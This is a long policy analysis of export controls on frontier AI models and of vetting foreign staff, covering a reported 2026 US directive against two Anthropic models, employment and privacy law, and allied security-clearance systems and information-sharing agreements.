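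5. Would the company need a licence to send the same information to that country? If so, it needs one before it shows the information to the employee, unless an exception applies.

Sharing information with a permanent resident in the United States does not count as an export, because the regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes citizens, permanent residents and protected people such as refugees. The law in effect treats permanent residents as settled in the United States. A permanent resident who takes files containing that information to Shanghai has still exported them, as a citizen would have.

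Immigration officials, however, grant green cards, including those held by Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, without considering whether the holder should see a company's most valuable technology.

### The letter of 12 June

As far as is known, the United States had never used export controls against a particular frontier model before June 2026. The administration had earlier considered barring foreign employees from such models, but left the idea out of an executive order of 2 June because the industry objected, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites.

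Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two share the same underlying model but that Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told the government that users could get around those safeguards, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken the concern seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

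At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence for any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The letter expressly included deemed exports. The stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

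The letter therefore covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom had presumably helped build the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a ban on "any foreign national", including its employees. That is broader than the letter, which applied to foreign persons, because a Canadian with a green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person.

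An article on the legal site Mondaq says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. It objected that the government had given no details of its concern. It said the demonstration it had reviewed showed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department partly lifted the restrictions. Its second letter, dated 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was designed for the public. The reported text of the exemption did not require anyone to vet them individually.

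On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, including those on deemed exports, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of the reported conditions concerned staff. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. By then it had changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq.

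### Whether the letter was lawful

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence because of a risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use such grounds against every foreign person in the world. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, raised questions about what the new use of the law would mean for other AI companies.

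On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. It has good arguments. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code, and customers who use Fable 5 this way never see its weights. Congress is also considering a bill to extend export control to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

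These arguments help a customer in Toronto much more than a foreign researcher at the developer. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology. A court could therefore strike down a ban on foreign customers but leave in place a ban on foreign staff who handle weights. The government would still have to show that the weights are controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that technology, in export law, means information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and that the letter did not specify the items.

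Since then the published rules have moved the other way. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, had added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its control list. It never enforced that rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinded it. The new rule mainly restricts chips and the data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), list the model weights entry among the deletions.

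No entry on the control list now names model weights, but another letter could restrict them within hours. Developers cannot plan their staffing around such a rule because they cannot read it in advance.

### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign persons near controlled technology for decades. They use a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access the technology and under what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At a chip company, the plan might keep a foreign engineer out of one laboratory and one set of folders but let her work normally everywhere else.

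AI models complicate export control because they can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. Just Security gives the example of a pre-release test of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. If it can, its answer may be controlled, and the company has released it to the person who typed the question. The article recommends that developers log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. That seems right, but the log would collect the most dangerous answers in one place, so the people who read it would need to be vetted as carefully as those who run the tests.

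For screening, the article recommends borrowing from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military technology. The section covers foreign companies that are authorised to hold American defence data and employ people of several nationalities. Allied governments and companies had complained that the older rules, which required approval by nationality, forced them to break their own anti-discrimination laws.

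Under section 126.18, nationality alone does not bar an employee. The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government, or it can screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The contacts that count include:

- regular travel to such a country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents or nationals
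- continuing business ties there, or pay from there
- a home there
- any other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on

An employee with substantive contacts is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. An American AI company could not use section 126.18 to avoid a licence, because the section was written for companies abroad, but it could use the same questions in its own vetting. They are better than asking where someone was born, but applying them still takes judgement, because on a literal reading almost any Chinese researcher with living parents has continuing contact with Chinese nationals.

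### Two researchers, one job

Hannah, who is British, and Jun, who is Chinese, are hypothetical applicants for the same job at an American developer. The job involves adjusting training runs, working with engineers on controlled chip technology, and testing unreleased models for weapons knowledge. Both would need temporary work visas. The employer has to certify whether it needs an export licence for an applicant when it petitions for the visas AI researchers most often use, so the question arises before either can start.

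| Part of the job | Hannah | Jun |
|---|---|---|
| Working with the weights | Normally no licence, as no list entry names them | The same |
| Controlled chip technology | An exception for partner countries may cover her | No comparable exception; the company must apply for a licence |
| Tests that might produce military data | Needs State Department approval or an exemption | The State Department's policy is to refuse |

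Jun's licence application would cover only him. Officials would review his résumé to assess the risk that he might pass the technology on, and could approve the application on condition that the company follows its control plan. Until they decide, the company has to keep him away from the chip work. It should probably keep him off all the weapons tests too, because it cannot know beforehand whether an answer will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or the stricter arms rules. He could still do the rest of the job. Hannah might be able to start all of the work sooner, particularly if the AUKUS exemption for Britain and Australia applied to her.

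Suppose Hannah advises a robotics start-up in Shenzhen, which pays her and flies her there three times a year. Jun has not been back to China for six years, has no money there, and calls his retired parents on Sundays. Jun is the harder case under export licensing, which starts with nationality, but the substantive-contacts test would rightly treat Hannah as the harder one.

A change of legal status can matter more than anything Jun or Hannah does. If Jun became a permanent resident, the company could drop his deemed-export licence the next day, although his parents would be just as vulnerable as before. If Hannah had been born in China and later become British, the Commerce Department would treat her as British, but her Chinese citizenship would also count under the arms rules.

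### Hiring only Americans

A company usually cannot legally avoid export-control work by hiring only US citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to prefer citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. It makes an exception for jobs where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. Export law does not require it, because it treats all these groups like citizens. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show foreign passports for its export checks.

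The Act does not protect Hannah or Jun against a preference for citizens, because both would hold temporary visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects them against discrimination by national origin, but the Supreme Court held in 1973 that this does not, by itself, forbid an employer to turn away non-citizens. A company therefore faces less legal risk under Title VII if it refuses every visa holder than if it hires Hannah and rejects Jun because he comes from China. This gives an employer worried about liability a reason to choose the broader ban, which is the worse policy. In California the broader ban is also legally risky, because the federal appeals court there has read an older civil-rights law as forbidding private employers to discriminate against non-citizens.

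Title VII's national-security exception lets an employer turn away someone who has not met a security requirement that the government imposes under a statute or executive order. This covers jobs that require a clearance. It probably does not cover a company's own vetting standard, even one closely copied from the government's, and a voluntary partnership under NSPM-11 would also be a doubtful basis for using the exception. If the government refuses an export licence for an employee, the company must keep that employee from the technology the licence would have covered, but the refusal does not entitle it to reject every applicant from the same country.

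The safest course is to ask everyone who has accepted a job offer the same questions about status and foreign ties, and to keep the answers separate from the paperwork that proves their right to work. A company that questions only people with foreign-sounding names risks a lawsuit.

### Background reports and the California rule

Employers often pay an outside firm to check applicants. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers these checks and requires the employer to tell the applicant in writing and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. The Act lets federal agencies withhold a report in some national-security cases, but private companies have no such exemption. When an outside firm investigates suspected misconduct by existing staff, the Act lets the employer provide a summary after the investigation instead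 of giving notice before it. Another federal law forbids most private employers to use polygraphs for screening.

California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, goes further. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an outside firm reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the candidate's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report whether or not it hires them.

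Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. In his view, "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." He has a point, because a planted candidate who read such a report would learn which of his connections investigators had found or missed, and his handlers could use that to prepare the next candidate better.

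But the Act does not forbid the check, and the right to a copy protects the people these checks are most likely to misidentify. Many Chinese people share a name once it is written in English, so a search that links an applicant to a military university may have found somebody else, and the applicant may be the only person who can point out the mistake.

The Just Security article describes two remedies. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, as part of the vetting help it has offered. Or Congress could override the California procedure, but only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The override is more transparent, because everyone could see which jobs had lost the protection. A bare recommendation from an intelligence agency would be almost impossible to challenge. Under either remedy, a candidate who loses the job because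 of an allegation should at least learn its substance, with sources and methods removed, and be able to respond to someone independent.

### Britain and the European Union

American developers also employ researchers in London, Paris and Zurich, where they cannot simply apply their American procedures. Britain's Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race, so a British employer that rejected an applicant for being Chinese would be discriminating directly, and a good business reason alone would not be a defence. The Act does allow proportionate measures to safeguard national security. A rule limited to people who can copy a model's weights might qualify, but one covering the whole office very probably would not. A condition in an American export licence would not automatically excuse the employer.

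UK data-protection law requires a lawful basis for the checks, limits them to what the job needs, and restricts the use of criminal records. Applicants can normally ask to see what the employer holds about them, but the employer may withhold data where national security requires it. That is close to what Lyons wants for California.

EU equality law protects Jun less. Its race discrimination directive covers ethnic origin but not differences in treatment based on nationality, although many member states have stricter laws. A Spanish applicant in France has stronger rights than Jun, because EU free-movement law forbids employers there from preferring French applicants.

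Data protection law is the bigger obstacle. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an applicant's consent is seldom a sound legal basis for vetting, because she can hardly refuse and still expect the job. A private company can generally process criminal records only where EU or national law allows it, and it needs special grounds to process information about someone's ethnicity or political opinions. A developer that signed the EU's code of practice has therefore promised to run background checks that can lawfully go deeper in some countries than in others.

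### Exclude, or judge each person

Some American politicians oppose judging people individually when they come from certain countries. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the energy secretary to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, according to IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026). They cited more than 5,000 visits in the 2025 fiscal year and China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Their bill, the GATE Act, covers government laboratories but not private developers, though the same reasoning applies to both. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so any such bill would need their support in the new year.

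The number of visits does not show how many visitors stole anything. The argument from coercion is much better. Vetting looks for signs that a person is disloyal, greedy or in debt, and Jun may be none of these. He could answer every interview question honestly, pass, and two years later hear from his mother that two polite officials had visited her flat in Hangzhou to ask about his work. Nothing in his file would have predicted what he did next, because nothing about him had changed. Continuous vetting would not help much either, because American databases would not record the officials' visit.

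Excluding foreign nationals might protect them, because a foreign service has little reason to threaten the parents of someone who cannot reach anything valuable. A clear rule also costs little to administer, and a foreign service cannot train a candidate to get round it because it depends on nationality.

Foreign services also recruit Americans. Ames, Manning and Snowden were all US citizens. The coercion argument also applies to a naturalised citizen whose brother works for a state company abroad, but a ban based on nationality would not exclude her. Excluding her because of her ancestry would be racial discrimination.

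A ban also sends skilled people to competitors. According to Just Security, China recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming and has approached leading scientists with no ties to the country. Excluding existing staff is riskier still, because they take their knowledge of the training methods with them. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech who lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He went back to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

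The security benefit of removing foreign nationals depends on how much more likely they are than other staff to be hostile or open to coercion, which nobody knows. As a rough example, suppose that 40 people can copy a developer's weights and eight of them are Chinese nationals. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the others is hostile or open to coercion, and that the rate among the eight is five times as high. Replacing the eight with people at ordinary risk would cut the expected number of such people with access from 0.072 to 0.04, a fall of 44%. Even at the higher rate, there is a 96% chance that all eight were trustworthy. If their true rate were the same as everyone else's, removing them would bring no security benefit.

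The case for exclusion is therefore weak for most jobs, because exclusion gives up a large share of the field's talent to remove a risk that better access controls would also reduce. The case is much stronger for the few dozen people who could copy the weights. Even for them, the company should ask who could put pressure on the person and how, rather than which passport the person holds. That question would apply to both Sofia and Jun, and either might be able to answer it satisfactorily. Requiring two people to approve every operation on the weights would also help, because a foreign intelligence service would then have to coerce both.

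American law makes it harder than it should be for a company to adopt a rule about relatives in coercive states. Such a rule would exclude people of some national origins far more often than others, so a company that adopted it on its own could face claims under Title VII. Congress could remove that risk by writing the rule into a statute that limits it to named kinds of access and allows an appeal to someone outside the company.

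## How allied countries clear people

The United States reserves ordinary clearances for its citizens, but some of its closest allies do not. Britain and Canada give more weight to whether officials can check a person's past, so Jun, the hypothetical Chinese researcher, might be able to hold a clearance in London that he could not hold in California. Allied countries also differ in how far back they look, whether they interview people and how often they check again, and a government that accepts another country's clearance has to accept these differences.

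### Britain's levels

British vetting begins with an employment check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), for anyone with access to government assets. The employer checks the person's identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions (those the law still requires people to declare). According to the British government's guide *National security vetting*, the BPSS is not a formal clearance.

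The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) is for people who work near public figures at risk of attack, can enter certain vulnerable sites without an escort, or have information that terrorists would value. The applicant fills in a security questionnaire. Officials check the employer's records, including sick leave, and both spent and unspent convictions. They also search the records of the Security Service (MI5).

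The Security Check (SC) allows regular access to SECRET material and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET. It adds a credit check and, in exceptional cases, an interview. Developed Vetting (DV), for frequent access to TOP SECRET, adds a full review of the person's and any partner's finances, a detailed interview, and interviews with referees.

SC and DV also cover people who never see classified material but whose posts would let them do as much damage as someone who does. The American rules have no close equivalent for a company's own commercial work. A British department could argue that an engineer who can copy a frontier model's weights meets this test, even though the weights are unclassified. But a department can require vetting only for posts it is responsible for, and most jobs at private AI companies are not the responsibility of any department.

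An Enhanced Security Check sits between SC and DV. It adds an interview and questionnaires about finances and internet use, and it covers posts that give access to designated information systems. A similar check would suit Karl, the invented cluster administrator, better than DV, which is slower because investigators also interview referees.

Departments commonly expect three years' residence in Britain for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), five for Security Check (SC) clearance and ten for Developed Vetting (DV). A shorter stay does not automatically disqualify anyone, but British records contain little about time spent abroad. No general rule limits clearances to citizens, but departments reserve some posts for British nationals, and some documents may be seen only by British nationals.

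### The AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. In its 2025 job advertisements, it required successful candidates to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) and strongly preferred people who could also get a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC). It listed a higher clearance only for jobs that needed one.

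Neither check includes a credit search or a routine interview. An evaluator who studies whether an unreleased model can help with cyberattacks might therefore receive lighter vetting than a clerk who files SECRET documents. The lighter vetting is easier to defend if the evaluator can use the model only through an interface and cannot copy its weights. However, a few of the institute's staff may learn details of a model's weaknesses that are as sensitive as the weights, and a CTC seems insufficient for them.

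The institute has good reason to keep its entry requirements low, because it competes for researchers with companies that pay far more. Civil Service rules normally admit British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans, but the institute said in its job advertisements that it might be able to hire people of any nationality, and it encouraged those outside the normal rules to apply. Jun has not been back to China for six years. If he had spent that time in London, he could meet the residence expectation for a CTC, though MI5's records might still count against him and he would probably never learn why.

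### Who decides, and who can overrule

UK Security Vetting (UKSV), a unit of the Cabinet Office, investigates people who need clearance. It grades its concerns as low, moderate or high and can support clearance, support it with measures to manage the risk, or oppose it. Baroness Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, described this process in *Security Vetting Debate* (2026), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, while explaining how the Foreign Office had been able to override UKSV in the case of Peter Mandelson, the government's choice as ambassador to Washington.

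Departments almost always follow the advice of UK Security Vetting (UKSV). But the employing department "ultimately owns the risk", Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, said in Parallel Parliament's *Senior Civil Servants* (2026). In late January 2025, UKSV advised against clearing Peter Mandelson, and Foreign Office officials reportedly overruled it about 48 hours later, according to Elliott in *Peter Mandelson failed security vetting before US role*.

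Leaving the decision with the department makes some sense, because it knows the job and can manage the risk by changing the job. Officials pressed Mandelson to give up his stake in Global Counsel, a consultancy he had helped to found, whose clients included TikTok. Sofia, the hypothetical American engineer with shares in a foreign start-up, might have received a similar request. But a department that badly wants to appoint someone is poorly placed to judge whether that person is a security risk.

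The government later suspended the Foreign Office's power to overrule UKSV, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers. It now also requires political appointees to diplomatic posts to pass vetting before it announces their names. In April 2026 the prime minister asked Sir Adrian Fulford, a former judge, to review the whole DV process. The government had still not published his findings in mid-October, when the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026) quoted the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, as saying she did not understand "what the holdup is".

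An ally would want to know how common such overrides are. Jarvis gave no figure when an MP asked how many people departments had appointed against UKSV's advice in the previous five years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026). A foreign government that receives confirmation of a British DV cannot tell from public information whether UKSV supported it.

### Aftercare and waiting times

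British officials call what follows a clearance "aftercare". Holders must report changes such as a new partner, money trouble or an arrest, and DV holders normally have a yearly security appraisal that involves their manager. UKSV can also attach aftercare to a particular clearance. A parliamentary question in UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) lists the possible results of a DV application as an award, an award with aftercare, an award with restrictions, a refusal, and a refusal that leads to a review.

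Departments must formally review a DV clearance after seven years and an SC or CTC after ten. The limit is seven years for SC and five for CTC if the person works for a contractor without a facility clearance. A department can review anyone sooner.

The last detailed public figures on how long British clearances take are from 2022. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) reports that United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) completed 7% of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within its 95-day target in April 2022, rising to 54% by November. According to Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), UKSV finished a recovery programme in April 2024, and Jarvis told Parliament in November 2025 that it was meeting all its targets.

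Jarvis would not give waiting times when an MP asked about the longest ones, replying that detailed figures could "prejudice national security", according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). His reason is hard to accept, since the United States publishes average times and Australia publishes results against its targets. Ministers can also change the targets, so an employer who hears that UKSV is meeting them still cannot tell a recruit when she might start.

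### Australia

Australia's system is closer to the American one. Applicants at every level must be Australian citizens unless an agency obtains a waiver for exceptional reasons. Dual citizens are eligible. As in the United States, a person cannot apply without a sponsor.

The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA), part of the Defence Department, runs the first three clearance levels. Baseline covers material up to PROTECTED, which is sensitive but below SECRET, and the agency checks the applicant's previous five years. Negative Vetting 1 covers SECRET. The agency checks ten years and the applicant's finances, and ASIO, the domestic intelligence service, makes an assessment. Negative Vetting 2 covers TOP SECRET and adds an interview. "Negative" means that vetters look for reasons to refuse a clearance.

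Australia used to have a fourth clearance level, Positive Vetting, for access to the most sensitive secrets. It included a psychological assessment. Since 2023 ASIO has been replacing it with the TOP SECRET-Privileged Access clearance. ASIO both investigates and decides these cases, so a department cannot overrule the investigators because it wants to fill a post. But this also gives an intelligence service great power, and its standard for the clearance is not public.

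AGSVA reports each year on its speed, its customers' ratings and the quality of its decisions. In recent years its benchmark times have been 20 working days for Baseline, 70 for Negative Vetting 1 and 100 for Negative Vetting 2. An Australian AI company that won a SECRET contract could at least plan for a wait of more than three months.

### Canada

Canada's lowest ordinary level, reliability status, gives access to "Protected" information, such as personal or commercial data whose release could harm someone but not the national interest. The checks normally go back five years and cover identity, education, references, credit history and fingerprints. Canada therefore checks the finances of many people who see nothing classified, whereas Britain starts financial checks at SC.

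A Secret clearance adds an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and extends the background check to cover ten years. A Top Secret clearance covers the same ten years, but investigators usually go further and may interview people who know the applicant. Some intelligence and security posts require an enhanced version that includes a polygraph. Officials renew Top Secret clearances after five years and the two lower levels after ten.

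Canada does not generally require citizenship for a clearance, though particular posts or documents may. Officials must be able to verify an applicant's history, which may mean asking other countries for police records. A researcher from a country that does not answer Canadian enquiries is therefore at a disadvantage, even if she has done nothing wrong.

In Canada, only the head of a department can refuse a clearance. Anyone refused can complain to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent body that can see the classified evidence. The agency can only make recommendations, but it provides roughly the outside check that American nuclear workers generally lack.

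### Japan's new economic clearance

Until recently Japan had no security clearance for most information that concerns technology companies. A secrecy law passed in 2013 covers defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, and nearly everyone cleared under it works for the government. The Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information, in force since 16 May 2025, extends vetting to economic security information.

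The new law protects unpublished government information about essential infrastructure and supply chains if a leak could harm national security. This might include a weakness in the power grid's control systems or a plan for a shortage of a critical material. A ministry must designate the information and can share it with a company only after approving the company's safeguards and signing a contract. The ministry cannot use the law to declare a private company's own technology secret, so a Japanese developer's model weights would normally fall outside it, much as American weights fall outside the US classification system.

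The ministry checks officials and company employees who will handle the information. It looks at seven subjects:

- links to espionage, terrorism or similar activity that threatens this infrastructure
- criminal and disciplinary record
- past mishandling of information
- drug misuse
- mental illness that might affect judgement
- drinking
- debts and finances

The Cabinet Office normally carries out the investigation, and the ministry that holds the information decides. Approval lasts up to ten years.

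The government cannot vet an employee without her consent. Her employer learns whether she passed or declined, and may not use that to dismiss her or penalise her in other work. But an engineer hired for a single classified project may not feel free to refuse. The employee must also give the names, dates of birth, nationalities and addresses of close family and anyone who lives with her, and the law does not require their consent.

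One of the main arguments for the law was that it would help Japanese clearances gain recognition abroad. Japanese companies had complained that they missed foreign government contracts, joint research and even technical meetings because their staff had no clearance that other governments understood. The expert panel that prepared the law therefore wanted a system that allies would regard as equivalent to their own. However, the law's stated purpose is Japan's own security, and it cannot oblige the US or British government to accept a Japanese clearance.

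The law also covers only information roughly equivalent to the lower level that many allies call Confidential, so a Japanese engineer who needed more sensitive material would still need clearance under the 2013 law.

### France and the European Union

The European Union has no investigators of its own, so it relies on member states to vet the people who read its classified information. France, for example, has two national clearance levels, Secret and Très Secret. A security service examines the applicant's file, including family and foreign ties, and gives an opinion. The responsible ministry then decides and can depart from that opinion, as Britain's Foreign Office did with Mandelson. French clearances last up to seven years for Secret and five for Très Secret.

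Suppose a French engineer joins a project that uses information marked SECRET UE, the EU's second-highest level. France certifies that she holds a suitable clearance, someone briefs her on the EU's rules, and the project lets her see what she needs. A Finnish or Italian official can then share the information with her without asking for another investigation. If she took a job at the EU Council instead, the Council would ask France to investigate her and would then authorise her itself.

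The member states accept this because the Council's security rules set minimum standards. For clearances up to SECRET UE, the investigation must cover at least the last five years, and the country must review the clearance within ten years. TRÈS SECRET UE, the top level, requires an investigation covering at least the last ten years and a review within five years. Countries can set stricter rules, and France reviews Secret clearances after seven years. RESTREINT UE, the lowest marking, requires only a need to know and a briefing, with no clearance.

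### What a partner would notice

| Country and level | Depth of check | Citizenship or residence | Longest normal interval before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: BPSS | Identity, right to work, jobs, unspent convictions | Right to work in the UK | None set nationally |
| UK: CTC | Adds questionnaire, spent convictions and MI5 records | Usually 3 years' residence | 10 years |
| UK: SC | Adds credit record | Usually 5 years' residence | 10 years |
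| UK: DV | Adds full finances, interview and referees | Usually 10 years' residence | 7 years |
| Australia: Baseline | Records covering 5 years | Citizens | 15 years |
| Australia: Negative Vetting 1 | 10 years, finances, ASIO assessment | Citizens | 10 years |
| Australia: Negative Vetting 2 | Adds interview | Citizens | 7 years |
| Australia: Privileged Access | ASIO's most searching check | Citizens | Not published |
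| Canada: reliability status | 5 years, credit and fingerprints | History that officials can verify | 10 years |
| Canada: Secret | 10 years, intelligence-service assessment | History that officials can verify | 10 years |
| Canada: Top Secret | Deeper enquiries; polygraph for some posts | History that officials can verify | 5 years |
| Japan: economic security | Seven subjects, including finances and family | No citizenship rule in the law | 10 years |
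| France: Secret | Security-service enquiry | Mainly French citizens | 7 years |
| France: Très Secret | More searching enquiry | Mainly French citizens | 5 years |

The interview is the largest practical difference between the levels. According to the National Audit Office, UKSV received an average of 164,700 CTC and SC cases a year from 2018-19, against 17,900 for DV, so about nine in ten of these cases would not normally include an interview. Hannah, the hypothetical British researcher whom a start-up in Shenzhen pays, could probably get through an SC if she left the payments off her questionnaire, because a British credit report would not show money in a Chinese bank account. A DV interviewer who went through her finances and asked about her three trips a year would have a better chance of discovering the payments. The American check for Secret also relies mainly on records, so Washington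 could hardly object that SC is too shallow for the same level.

Even a deep check may not go far back. Ian Collard, the Foreign Office's chief security officer, wrote in September 2025 that vetting "predominantly looks at one's close contacts of recent years" and was not meant to cover a whole life, according to LBC's *Fresh Mandelson files show Foreign Office defended vetting*. Recent ties are probably the most dangerous, but a foreign intelligence service that prepares a candidate for many years could make sure the damaging part of his history comes before the period investigators examine most closely.

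The long intervals between reviews should worry a partner more than gaps in the first check, because most known insiders turned against their employers after they were hired. An ally without continuous vetting like America's relies on aftercare, which depends on employees and managers reporting problems. A British engineer could divorce, run up large debts and take money from a foreign company in the third year of an SC clearance, and no formal review would be due until the tenth.

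Britain, Australia, Japan and France do not list polygraphs among their ordinary clearance checks, and Canada uses them for a minority of posts. Polygraphs perform badly in screening, so an ally loses little by leaving them out. However, an American agency that requires a polygraph for a particular programme may still refuse to admit allied staff who have not taken one.

All these countries can clear someone with a second nationality, although Japan generally expects adult citizens to choose one. The second nationality may still matter to an American partner, because US arms export rules would treat a British-Iranian engineer with SC clearance as Iranian too.

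Non-citizens present a harder problem. Britain could clear Jun, a Chinese national, to SC after careful enquiries and truthfully confirm this to the US government. An American official who relied on that confirmation alone would be releasing secrets to someone the United States could not have cleared itself. The two governments therefore have to agree on whose citizens a clearance covers, as well as its level.

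## How security-of-information agreements make a clearance count abroad

Governments use security-of-information agreements to decide whose clearances to accept, and for what. Each government promises to protect the other's classified information and to confirm its own people's clearances when asked. Officials call this confirmation a security assurance. A government that accepts one relies on the other government's confirmation that a person is cleared. It does not grant the person its own clearance, and it may still refuse them access to any of its classified information.

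### The agreement between Britain and France

Britain and France signed a fairly typical agreement in March 2008, which the UK government published as *Mutual Protection of Classified Information*. It covers information the two governments exchange and information that goes to companies in either country.

The agreement includes a table matching the two countries' classification levels, so that a French official knows how to treat a document marked UK SECRET. These tables go out of date when a country changes its levels. Britain no longer has a CONFIDENTIAL level, so the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) tells British officials to generally handle an ally's CONFIDENTIAL papers as SECRET. It also warns them not to require a foreign official to hold a SECRET clearance to read his own country's CONFIDENTIAL documents.

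Each government must protect the other's information as well as it protects its own at the equivalent classification level. A country that guards its own secrets badly could therefore guard its ally's just as badly without breaching this obligation. The recipient may not pass the information to a third country, or use it for a new purpose, without the originator's consent. In Britain, a damaging disclosure of another state's confidential information can be a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989.

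Each side names a security authority to run the agreement. Britain's is in the Cabinet Office, and the Ministry of Defence has a separate authority for industry. A clearance counts abroad only when these authorities or their delegates confirm it, so an engineer cannot prove hers by emailing a certificate to a French company.

The agreement also settles which country vets a citizen of one who lives in the other, since both may hold records about her. Under Britain's international commitments, a person's home country usually does the vetting, though the host country occasionally can. Under the *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990), between the Dutch government and the Pentagon, each government certifies the clearances of its citizens who already work for cleared employers. If the other side wants to hire one of its citizens, it states whether that person would be eligible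 for a clearance.

Companies need confirmation too. If a French ministry wants a British company to hold classified papers on its premises, it asks the British authorities whether the company has a facility clearance. If the company doesn't have one, the ministry can ask the authorities to start the clearance process, but the company can't. Britain does not issue certificates for companies to show to customers, so each foreign customer has to ask the authorities.

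The remaining clauses cover visits, inspections and losses. Anyone who needs access to classified information at a site in the other country must get approval before travelling. Security officials can visit each other to see how the other side stores and handles information, but these agreements do not normally let them read an individual's vetting file. If one side discovers or suspects that it has lost the other's information, it must investigate and tell the originator.

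### General, military and industrial agreements

A general agreement covers classified information from any part of either government, while a military one covers only defence information. The United Nations treaty series includes a military agreement between the United States and Greece. If two countries had only a military agreement, their energy ministries would need some other arrangement to share a classified report on weaknesses in the power grid.

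Britain makes a similar distinction. The Cabinet Office negotiates general agreements, which are legally binding treaties that apply to every department. The Ministry of Defence negotiates separate arrangements for defence information, often as memoranda of understanding. The narrowest agreements cover a single purchase. For example, the US Department of Defense's *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement* provides wording for the sale of one weapons system.

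Companies do much of the classified work but do not sign these agreements, so governments often add an industrial annex. The annex sets out how to confirm a company's facility clearance, what security terms to put in its contracts and who will supervise it. Britain and the United States, for example, made a general agreement in 1961 and added an Industrial Security Annex in 1984. A later agreement on technical cooperation, published by the UK government, applies both.

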